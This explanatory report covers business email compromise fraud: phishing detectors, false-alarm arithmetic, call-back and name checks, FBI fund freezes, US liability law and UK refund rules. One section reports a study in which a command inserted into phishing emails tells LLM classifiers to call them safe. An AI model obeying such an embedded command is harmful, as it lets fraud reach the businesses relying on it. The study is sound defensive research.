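D-Fence flagged nearly everything in the first two tests and nothing in the third. It had learned to rely heavily on how many servers a message had passed through, which varies a lot between legitimate emails. Its failure illustrates a criticism by Pajola and others, reported in *An LLM Agent-Based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures* (Miyamoto, Iimura and Michishita, 2026), that the near-perfect scores researchers get on outdated emails are a poor guide to performance in real use.

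However, the third test suits PiMRef because its creators generated the emails and discarded 5,758 that named nonexistent organizations, which PiMRef could not have looked up. The paper's summary gives PiMRef's false-alarm rate as 0.81 percent, but the detailed results give 1.19 percent and list 0.81 percent for SpamAssassin.

PiMRef would probably have flagged the ServiceNow campaign, since the supposed executives wrote from outside their companies. It would not recognize Kellet Lumber unless Dunmore added its suppliers to the list of known identities, which the design allows. It misses emails sent from a hijacked mailbox, because the identity and domain match. Liu and colleagues do not aim to detect that kind of BEC, and say it calls for sender history and payment approval controls.

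#### Asking a chatbot for a verdict

General-purpose language models can also identify phishing emails without special training. Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested three models on 1,000 phishing and 1,000 genuine emails from a public collection. GPT-4o classified 95 percent of the emails correctly, compared with 94 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 88 percent for Grok-3.

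The results looked worse when only 20 of 200 emails were phishing. With the same prompt, which listed warning signs including grammatical errors, 58 percent of GPT-4o's alerts were correct. With a shorter prompt that only asked for a verdict, 76 percent were correct, though such differences are very uncertain with 20 phishing emails.

The researchers then tested several ways to mislead the models:

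- They had GPT-4o rewrite 189 phishing emails in professional business language. All three models had caught the originals in the earlier test. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 24 of the new versions, GPT-4o missed 8 and Grok-3 missed none. But Grok-3 also flagged 24 percent of genuine English emails in another test, so it may have caught the rewrites partly because it flags so much.
- They inserted a command to classify the email as safe, a trick known as prompt injection. Grok-3 then missed 12.3 percent of 1,000 phishing emails, GPT-4o 4.2 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 1.3 percent. The models had not necessarily caught all of these emails before, so some of the misses may have nothing to do with the command.
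- They translated genuine emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. Claude Sonnet 4's false alarms rose from 2.4 to 24.1 percent on average.

Combining tricks did not always help the attacker. An email that orders its reader to call it safe is itself suspicious. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 12.7 percent of the reworded emails, but only 2.9 percent when they also contained one of six inserted commands. GPT-4o's misses fell from 4.2 to 1.1 percent.

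Ganiuly and Smaiyl (2025), in *Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, also found that rewording an email can change a model's verdict. GPT-4 gave the same verdict on 93 percent of emails after minimal rewording, but on 84 percent after heavy rewording. They excluded texts shorter than about 15 words, so the results do not cover the very short messages that start some BEC attacks. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they would still have to judge requests that may look exactly like honest ones.

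### Ten frauds in a million emails

Even an excellent detector can produce mostly false alarms when fraud is rare. Suppose a company receives a million emails, of which 10 are BEC, and its detector catches 99 percent of frauds and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of honest emails. It would flag about 1,000 honest emails and 10 fraudulent ones.

Frauds caught = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

False alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

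Only about 1 alert in 100 is real. For half to be real, the detector could wrongly flag at most about 1 genuine email in 100,000. No detector described here has shown a rate that low on a large sample. PiMRef flagged 0.28 percent of 90,155 genuine emails from older public collections, which would mean about 2,800 false alarms per million. Typically, an organization had sent the flagged email through an outside service, from a related company's domain or from someone's personal address. Exceptions for the ten most frequent senders would have removed 86 percent of the false alarms.

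Adding phishing emails to a trial can make a detector's alerts look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. Liu and colleagues ran the detector PiMRef on 9,369 emails in three volunteers' mailboxes, and 90 percent of its alerts were correct. However, the researchers had planted 87 of the phishing emails, and the volunteers reported only six real ones. The published figures are consistent with 93 correct alerts and 10 false ones. On those counts, 6 of 16 alerts, or 38 percent, would have been correct without the planted emails.

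Investigating a thousand false alarms is worthwhile only if enough of the detected frauds would have succeeded. Adjei and Ayivor put the cost of investigating a false alarm at $25 and the cost of a missed fraud at $129,192, the average BEC loss reported to the FBI for 2024. At those figures, the false alarms cost $25,000 and the 9.9 catches save almost $1.3 million. But the FBI's average mostly reflects frauds that succeeded. If only one fraudulent email in 1,000 leads to a payment, as in the earlier profit example, the catches save about $1,300. The detector pays for itself only if at least 1 in 50 of the fraudulent emails it catches would have led to a loss of that average size. The $25 also doesn't include the harm done when tired reviewers start dismissing alerts without reading them.

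Checking only emails that ask for money to go to a new account would greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose 5,000 of the million emails make such a request, including all ten frauds. The same error rates would produce about five false alarms. In practice the detector would do worse on this group, because genuine and false changes of bank details look alike. But a company that gets 1,000 emails a day would see about five such requests a day, few enough for staff to check each one with a call-back.

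### Why detecting AI text doesn't detect fraud

Even if a detector correctly identifies an email as AI-written, a bookkeeper still doesn't know whether it is fraudulent. Honest staff use chatbots to fix their grammar, translate a message or soften a complaint, and criminals use them for much the same purposes.

Suppose that AI helped write 20 percent of the honest emails in the earlier example and 14 percent of the frauds, Columbia and Barracuda's estimate for April 2025. A perfect detector of AI writing would flag about 200,000 honest emails and one or two frauds. A flagged email would be slightly less likely than average to be fraudulent. Even if AI had written all ten frauds, only 1 in 20,000 flagged emails would be fraudulent. The 20 percent figure is an assumption, but the result would be nearly as bad at 5 percent.

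Some fraud detectors may flag genuine emails because AI has polished the writing. Dube's system treated GPT-4's rewrites of an employee's emails as false, although they made the same points as the originals. It could therefore also flag a real message that an employee had asked a chatbot to tidy up. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 500 genuine emails in the style of their AI-written phishing emails. The version of HelpHed in the table flagged 28 percent of them, about twice its rate on ordinary genuine emails, while PiMRef flagged none.

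### What readers can still notice

People in many countries used to be able to spot fraudulent emails by their clumsy language. Miyamoto and colleagues cite an analysis by the security company Proofpoint, which found that more than 80 percent of about 240 million fraudulent emails in May 2025 targeted Japanese speakers. Proofpoint attributes this largely to AI, which can now write natural Japanese. Staff who still look for bad grammar may trust a fraudulent email more because it is well written.

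The details of a request are a better guide to fraud than the way it is written. Recipients can check the sender's full address and the reply address, which Microsoft found did not match the supposed sender in the ServiceNow emails. They can also check whether the bank account makes sense for the payee. In Surfside Beach, the payment form listed a Utah bank account for a North Carolina contractor. When the email comes from a hijacked mailbox, the new bank account may be the only warning sign.

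Software can direct attention to such details. In a small experiment, Liu and colleagues asked 20 people with computing backgrounds to judge ten emails. Half of the participants saw PiMRef's explanations, which highlighted who the sender claimed to be and what the email asked for. Those participants were significantly more accurate than the others and took about 13.5 seconds less per email. The phishing emails were invitations to conferences and journals, so the experiment doesn't show that the same help would work on a false invoice.

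#### Does training work?

The evidence for staff training is discouraging. Liu and colleagues cite several studies to support their view that employees "remain highly susceptible to phishing despite security training". The two large university trials described earlier fit that view, since staff clicked on AI-written emails even though one university ran regular phishing exercises and the other had just warned its staff to expect one. Neither trial compared trained with untrained staff, so staff might have clicked more often without the exercises or the warning.

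Even effective training would leave companies at substantial risk. If training halved each employee's risk of entering a password on a false page, the chance that at least one of Dunmore's 20 employees would do so would fall from the 64 percent calculated earlier to 40 percent. At a company with 200 employees and the same training, the chance would be over 99 percent.

Training may work better at the payment step. Only a few people at a company can change a supplier's bank details, and teaching them a fixed rule for doing so is easier than teaching every employee to recognize a well-written fraudulent email.

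## Payment checks, recovery and who bears the loss

A company can stop a false change of bank details by confirming the change through another channel before it pays, without having to decide whether the email is genuine. Once the money has been sent, recovery depends mostly on speed. If recovery fails, the business that authorized the payment usually bears the loss under US law, even when the receiving bank's software had detected that the account belonged to someone else.

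### Four controls and the $48,000 invoice

In the invented example, Dunmore Builders sent $48,000 to a stranger's account because a message from Kellet Lumber's hijacked mailbox announced a change of bank. The table shows the estimated effect that four common controls would have had.

| Control | Cost to Dunmore | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Call-back check | A ten-minute phone call | Kellet says it has not changed banks, and Dunmore pays the old account |
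| Two-person approval | A few minutes of the owner's time | The money goes out, because the owner compares it only with the false invoice |
| Ten-day hold on new bank details | A late payment and perhaps an annoyed supplier | The money goes out before Kellet asks about it |
| Name check before payment | Seconds | The bookkeeper sees that the account is not in Kellet's name |

#### The call-back check

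A ten-minute call costs $5 at $30 an hour, so preventing one $48,000 loss covers the cost of 9,600 calls. The company in the earlier example that received about five requests a day to pay a new account would spend about 50 minutes a day on these calls.

Phoning to verify a payment request works only if the employee chooses the number. In a California case, the two sides of a personal injury lawsuit had agreed to settle for $475,000, payable by check. About a week later, an impostor posing as an administrator at the plaintiff's law firm asked the defendants' lawyers to wire the money to a different payee. The lawyers' accounting staff first spoke by phone to the other firm's supposed "Head of Finance", according to Williams Mullen's *Email Payment Scams* (2025), but the scammers had supplied the number. The real firm had used the same phone number since 1989, according to 2Civility's *Stop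 This Email Scam From Happening at Your Law Firm*, and a call to it would almost certainly have exposed the fraud.

An incoming call is no substitute for calling the number on file, even if the voice is familiar. A criminal with a clone of the Kellet clerk's voice could phone Dunmore's bookkeeper to "confirm" the new account, and could make Kellet's number appear on the screen. If the bookkeeper hangs up and dials the number on file, the clone is useless unless the criminal can also intercept that call. A criminal could do this with a SIM swap, for example, which moves a victim's mobile number to the criminal's phone. The FBI received only 971 SIM swap complaints in 2025, though it may have filed some cases under other crime types.

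The phone number on file can also be wrong. A criminal might ask a customer to update a supplier's phone number a month before asking it to update the bank details, so a change of phone number needs the same check as a change of bank details. If the criminal changes the bank details directly in a payment system, the company may not know to call because it receives no request.

No trial of call-back checks appears to have been published. The evidence is mainly frauds that a call would probably have stopped, and nobody can calculate a success rate from those, because the frauds that calls do stop seldom lead to lawsuits or news stories. The case for the check therefore rests on its logic, which is strong.

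#### Two-person approval

Under two-person approval, one employee prepares a payment and another releases it. This helps against a dishonest employee or a criminal who has stolen one person's banking password. It helps less against BEC, because both people may rely on the same false document.

Suppose the preparer and the approver, working independently, would each spot half of all false requests. Together they would spot 75 percent. If the approver only checks that the payment matches the invoice, as Dunmore's owner did, the two would still spot only 50 percent. The approver adds more by asking how the preparer confirmed the new account.

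A large company can add a second approver at little cost, but a company with one person in the office may have to interrupt the owner for every payment. UniBank's *2026 Nacha Rule Changes* advises business customers to use dual control "where appropriate", but gives no figures on whether it reduces losses. The best evidence is again a single case, the New York indictment, in which the investment firm's operations department allegedly stopped a $2.85 million transfer that a deceived employee had already authorized.

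#### A waiting period

A company can refuse to pay into a new account for some days after the request. The delay stops the criminal from relying on urgency and gives the real supplier time to notice, but it only helps if someone uses that time to check the change. Cabarrus County took weeks to pay and still lost the benefit of the delay, because the county and its contractor evidently never discussed the new account.

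A hold alone would have worked for Dunmore only if it had lasted until Kellet's clerk called about the unpaid bill, more than two weeks after the due date. Few suppliers would routinely accept a delay that long. A shorter hold makes more sense as time to complete a call-back check.

A company can also protect itself by phoning the supplier after the first payment to a new account to ask whether the money arrived. The call cannot save that payment, but it can save later ones. Abtron, the Ontario electrical contractor, made five payments to criminals before its supplier asked to be paid.

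Banking Exchange's *UK Mandates Banks to Reimburse Bank Transfer Fraud Victims* describes a UK Treasury proposal to let banks delay a payment for 72 hours when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. At the time, banks had to process or refuse a payment by the end of the next business day.

#### Matching the name to the account

In the UK's name check, Confirmation of Payee, the payer enters a name and account details, and the system reports whether the name matches the one on the account (Regulation Tomorrow, *PSR publishes consultation on Specific Direction 17*, 2026). The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) introduced it to stop misdirected payments and also expected it to reduce scams. In July 2026 the PSR proposed removing the rule's expiry date of 1 November 2026 and extending it to more firms.

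A name check is much less useful when only the receiving bank sees the result. In October 2018 Studco, a metal fabricator in New York State, received an email telling it to send payments for its Ohio steel supplier to a new account at 1st Advantage, a credit union in Virginia. Studco sent four payments totaling $558,868.71. The account belonged to a woman who had answered a job advertisement and believed she was handling money for real estate professionals. The credit union's software recorded a warning for each payment because the supplier's name did not match the account holder's, but nobody read the warnings, according to the court opinion in *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union*, published on FindLaw.

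The software produced hundreds to thousands of such warnings a day, some over a missing initial. The credit union's lawyers call almost all of the mismatches immaterial (Bredehoft and Pratt, 2025, *Brief in Opposition*). Dunmore's bookkeeper would be in a better position, with one warning to consider before paying a familiar supplier.

The fraudulent emails to Studco were also badly written, and the criminal clearly had no help from a language model. They used commas in place of periods and asked Studco to remit payment to the supplier's new "information". They also came from a domain ending in ".net" instead of the supplier's ".com". Studco did not phone the supplier and lost more than half a million dollars.

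A name check can fail if the criminal has an account with a plausible name. In the Clark County case, one account that received stolen money had "Construction" in its name. A criminal can also explain a mismatch in advance, for example by claiming the supplier now collects its bills through a finance company. It is unclear how much the UK check has reduced losses. Frontier Economics' *Independent APP scams evaluation final report presentation* lists both the check and the legislation on delayed payments as outside the scope of the evaluation for the PSR.

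### The Financial Fraud Kill Chain

The FBI can ask banks to freeze stolen money through its Financial Fraud Kill Chain:

1. The victim contacts its own bank immediately, asks it to recall the transfer and completes any indemnification documents, which typically protect the other bank if the recall proves unjustified.
2. The victim files a complaint with IC3, whatever the amount, and includes the full transaction details.
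3. IC3's Recovery Asset Team, set up in 2018, asks the receiving bank to freeze the money.
4. If the money has already moved and the team knows where it went, the team asks the next bank to freeze it too.
5. For a transfer abroad, the team works with FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau, and with law enforcement, including FBI offices overseas.

A complaint can get stolen money frozen when the victim's own calls fail. In August 2025, people buying a home wired over $449,000 after receiving an email that impersonated their lawyers. They reported the fraud to their bank, and the real lawyers tried without success to get help from the receiving bank. The Recovery Asset Team then requested a freeze, and the bank confirmed that the full amount was still in the account and on hold.

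#### The 2025 results

In 2025 the team handled 3,900 incidents in which criminals tried to steal $1.164 billion. Banks froze $679 million of it, or 58 percent.

| | Incidents | Amount frozen | Average frozen per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 3,574 | $507.0 million | $141,900 |
| International | 326 | $172.0 million | $527,500 |
| Total | 3,900 | $679.0 million | $174,100 |

The 58 percent covers incidents of other crimes as well as BEC, so it does not measure the share of BEC losses that victims recover. BEC used to account for most of these incidents, but the FBI reports a rise in tech support fraud and account takeovers in 2025 and does not publish BEC's share of the total. Of the 642 incidents with victims aged 60 or over, 104 were BEC and 360 were tech support fraud or account takeovers. The mix is probably different for businesses.

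The figure also covers only cases that the team took up. Victims who report within hours and give complete bank details are presumably more likely to get a freeze request and to benefit from one. IC3 received 24,768 BEC complaints in 2025, so even if all 3,900 incidents had been BEC, more than five in six complaints would have been outside the process. If all the frozen money had belonged to BEC victims, it would have equaled only 22 percent of reported BEC losses.

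The percentage is a share of the money, so large cases count for more, and it is a poor guide to what a typical victim will recover. A victim may get back nearly all of the money or almost none, depending on whether it has already been moved. A freeze only keeps the money where it is, and the victim may then have to wait for banks or a court to release it.

Dunmore would probably have recovered very little, because the man who received its $48,000 forwarded most of it on Monday and Dunmore learned of the fraud two weeks later. Even after the payment went out, a call to Kellet on Friday afternoon could have saved the money.

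#### One account in Missouri and Oregon

A freeze can also protect a later victim. The March 2025 freeze in the Missouri homebuyer's case led the receiving bank to question the Oregon city office's $6 million wire in April, and the city's bank then recalled it. The Recovery Asset Team found the link by searching its records after the FBI's Portland office reported the second theft.

*United States Files Forfeiture Action to Recover $6.7 Million in Stolen Funds* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon, 2025) identifies the victim as the City of Portland. The scammer allegedly posed as an employee of a city contractor, gained access to a payment system in February and changed the contractor's bank details. A call-back check that applies only to emailed requests would miss this kind of attack.

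The prosecutors describe the recovery differently from the FBI's annual report. They say the FBI seized $6,748,680 from the account under a warrant on 16 April, and do not mention a recall. Both descriptions may be right if the city's bank asked for the money back and the receiving bank held it until the seizure. After the seizure, the government filed a civil forfeiture case, asking a court for legal ownership of the money so that it could return the money to the victim.

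That one case accounts for about 1 percent of the $679 million, if the FBI counted it in its total.

### Who bears the loss in the United States

#### The payer and its bank

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law the states have enacted, governs most business wire transfers and ACH payments. It distinguishes payments the customer authorized from those someone else sent in the customer's name.

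If a criminal steals Dunmore's banking password and sends $48,000, Dunmore did not authorize the payment. The bank must refund it under a section that the University at Buffalo School of Law quotes, unless the payment counts as Dunmore's under the rules on security. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 4A-202*, the state's version of those rules, lets the bank treat the payment as the customer's if both had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. A customer can therefore bear the loss from a hacked login if it turned down a reasonable procedure, chose a weaker one and agreed in writing to be bound by it.

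In a typical BEC fraud, the bank does not need that defense. Dunmore's owner approved the payment, so Dunmore authorized it, even though a criminal deceived both the owner and the bookkeeper. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Complaint Dismissed Where Hacker Induced Wire Transactions Authorized by Bank's Customer* (2022) reports that a court dismissed a customer's claim against its own bank on this basis. The court treated authorization and the adequacy of the bank's security as separate steps, so once the customer had authorized the wires, it could not win by arguing that the bank should have verified them better.

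#### When the name and number do not match

Studco sued the credit union that received its money. The trial judge awarded Studco the full $558,868.71 plus legal costs, finding that reasonable routines would have alerted the credit union when the first payment arrived. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit reversed that judgment on 26 March 2025.

Article 4A allows a receiving bank to rely on the account number alone if it does not know that the name and number refer to different people. The appeals court held that the bank knows this only if an individual there actually knew it at the time of the deposit. What the bank could have learned by being careful does not count. According to the official commentary on Article 4A, the loss is left with the payer because the payer dealt with the impostor and could have avoided the loss by not using an account number it was unsure of.

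There is also a practical argument for the rule. The ACH network processes over 33 billion transfers a year, and reviewing every missing initial by hand would delay many legitimate payments. But the receiving bank is the only party that can see whose account it is, and the rule gives it little reason to read its own warnings, since doing so could give it the knowledge that makes it liable.

One of the three judges, James Wynn, thought there was evidence of actual knowledge. On 25 October 2018 the account holder's attempts to send money overseas had triggered an alert, and the credit union's compliance manager had opened an investigation. Studco's last two payments, worth more than $150,000, arrived in November. Wynn still agreed with the result, because he believed a payer can claim a refund only from its own bank, which must then pursue the receiving bank. Most courts that have considered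 the issue agree.

The payer's claim against its own bank may be stronger than it looks. When the name and number do not match, Massachusetts General Court's *Section 4A-207* excuses a payer that is not a bank from paying for the transfer, unless its bank proves that the payer had notice that banks might rely on the number alone. The bank can prove notice with a statement the payer signed, which can be part of the account agreement. Dunmore should therefore check what it signed when it opened its account. Without such notice, its bank might have to bear the $48,000 loss and try to recover the money from the man who received it.

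The US Supreme Court declined to review the case on 6 October 2025, as ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Fourth Circuit ruling* (2025) reports. The Fourth Circuit's ruling interprets Virginia law, so it does not bind courts elsewhere, but other states have enacted much the same text.

#### The payer and the supplier

Studco had to pay its supplier again. Whether Dunmore must also pay twice depends on its contract with Kellet and on who was more careless. Courts generally look at the contract first, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding Cyber Imposter Fraud and Liability Risks*. If the payer didn't use the agreed payment method, it still owes the full amount. If it followed the contract, the court asks which side was in the best position to prevent the fraud and failed to do so.

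In the California settlement case, the defendants bore the loss, and the plaintiff was still entitled to the $475,000. The appeals court pointed to several warning signs, including the late change from check to wire, the different payee and bank, and the new email addresses and phone numbers. The defendants' lawyers also knew that one phone number in the impostor's emails did not work.

The supplier can also bear the loss. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Business Email Compromise Fraud* notes that courts have reached different conclusions on similar facts, and that some have blamed the party whose poorly secured email let the criminals in. In a 2016 Virginia case, the court held that a defendant had substantially performed its duty to pay a settlement even though the money never reached the other side.

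Dunmore could argue that Kellet's clerk gave away the mailbox password and that the false bank details came from Kellet's real address. Kellet could reply that Dunmore changed the account without phoning to check. If their contract made any change of bank details invalid until both sides had confirmed it by phone, such a dispute would be easier to settle, and the fraud might not happen.

#### Insurance

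A company's cyber insurance may not cover BEC. 2Civility warns that such policies often exclude losses from voluntary transfers. An insurer can argue that nobody hacked the company's bank account, since an employee deliberately sent the money. Surfside Beach's insurer refused to cover the town's loss of about $545,000.

Some insurers sell separate cover for payments made under deception, often with a lower limit than the rest of the policy. They may require a call-back check as a condition of cover. A company that skips the call could lose the money and have its claim refused.

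### Nacha's fraud-monitoring rules

In 2026 Nacha, which writes the rules for the ACH network, began requiring banks and businesses to look for payments that criminals obtained by deception. Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* defines "False Pretenses" as getting someone to pay by misrepresenting one's identity, one's authority to act for another person, or who owns the account. The definition covers BEC, including vendor and payroll impersonation, but excludes scams involving fake or poor-quality goods.

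The rules took effect in two phases:

| Date | Sending side | Receiving side |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2026 | All banks that send ACH payments, and businesses and payment processors with at least 6 million payments in 2023 | Banks that received at least 10 million payments in 2023 |
| 19 June 2026 | All other businesses and payment processors | All other banks |

Everyone covered must have procedures "reasonably intended" to identify suspicious payments and must review those procedures at least once a year. Dunmore has been covered since June because it is a business that sends ACH payments. Nacha suggests that businesses control changes to suppliers' payment details, the step that failed in the example.

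The larger change may be for receiving banks, which have a role to play "for the first time", according to Nacha's managing director Devon Marsh (Nacha, 2026). Nacha lists signs they could look for, such as a business payment to a personal account, an unusually large deposit, or activity in a new or dormant account. Dunmore's $48,000 would have shown at least one of these signs. The receiving bank may delay access to the money while it investigates, and may send the payment back.

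However, the rules do not require banks to check a payment before processing it. A bank could comply and still spot Dunmore's payment on Tuesday, a day after the money had moved on. The rules also leave liability under Article 4A unchanged, so a bank that ignores them is accountable to Nacha but does not automatically owe the victim anything.

The rules may still affect some lawsuits. A bank employee who investigates a suspicious deposit may notice that the names do not match, and the bank would then have actual knowledge of the mismatch when the next payment arrived. This would matter most in cases like Studco's, with several payments over a few weeks. No published result yet shows whether the rules have reduced losses.

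### Mandatory refunds in the United Kingdom

The UK puts more of the loss on banks. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund eligible victims deceived into authorizing a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The sending firm can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who did not take enough care, but neither exception applies to customers whose vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves.

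Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, compared the policy's first year with 2023 ("APP" stands for authorised push payment, the UK term for such transfers). It found that the value of these scams on the UK's main instant payment network fell by 21 percent, or about £73 million a year, and that the share of losses refunded rose from 54 to 65 percent. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) puts the refund rate at 97 percent for claims the rule covers.

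The evaluation could not compare firms under the rule with similar firms outside it, because the rule applied to the whole market at once. Losses fell most at firms that previously had the highest fraud rates, which supports the view that the rule helped. Firms also said the rule led them to strengthen their controls. The incentive was newest for firms receiving the payments, which had generally not had to refund anything before. A rule that makes the criminal's bank pay half could also make accounts for stolen money harder to get, which matters if a shortage of accounts limits BEC.

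Some of the fraud may have moved to international scams, which the rule does not cover and which increased by £39 million a year. Frontier Economics estimates that if the rule caused all of that increase, its net effect was between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. The evaluation found no sign that changes in customers' behavior had affected fraud levels, although critics worry that refunds make people careless. Only 24 percent of consumers knew about the policy.

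Most business victims are not eligible for these refunds. The rule covers individuals, charities and microenterprises. UK payment law defines a microenterprise as a business with fewer than ten employees and annual turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €2 million. An eight-person company like Abtron might qualify, depending on its finances, but Dunmore, with 20 employees, would not. Frontier Economics does not report separate results for microenterprises in its main findings, so the 21 percent fall is weak evidence about BEC.

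The PSR planned a formal consultation for December 2026 on changes to the refund policy, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). The PSR is mainly concerned that refunds still vary from one firm to another. For a UK company of Dunmore's size, the name check is the more useful protection because it can warn the bookkeeper before the $48,000 leaves the account.
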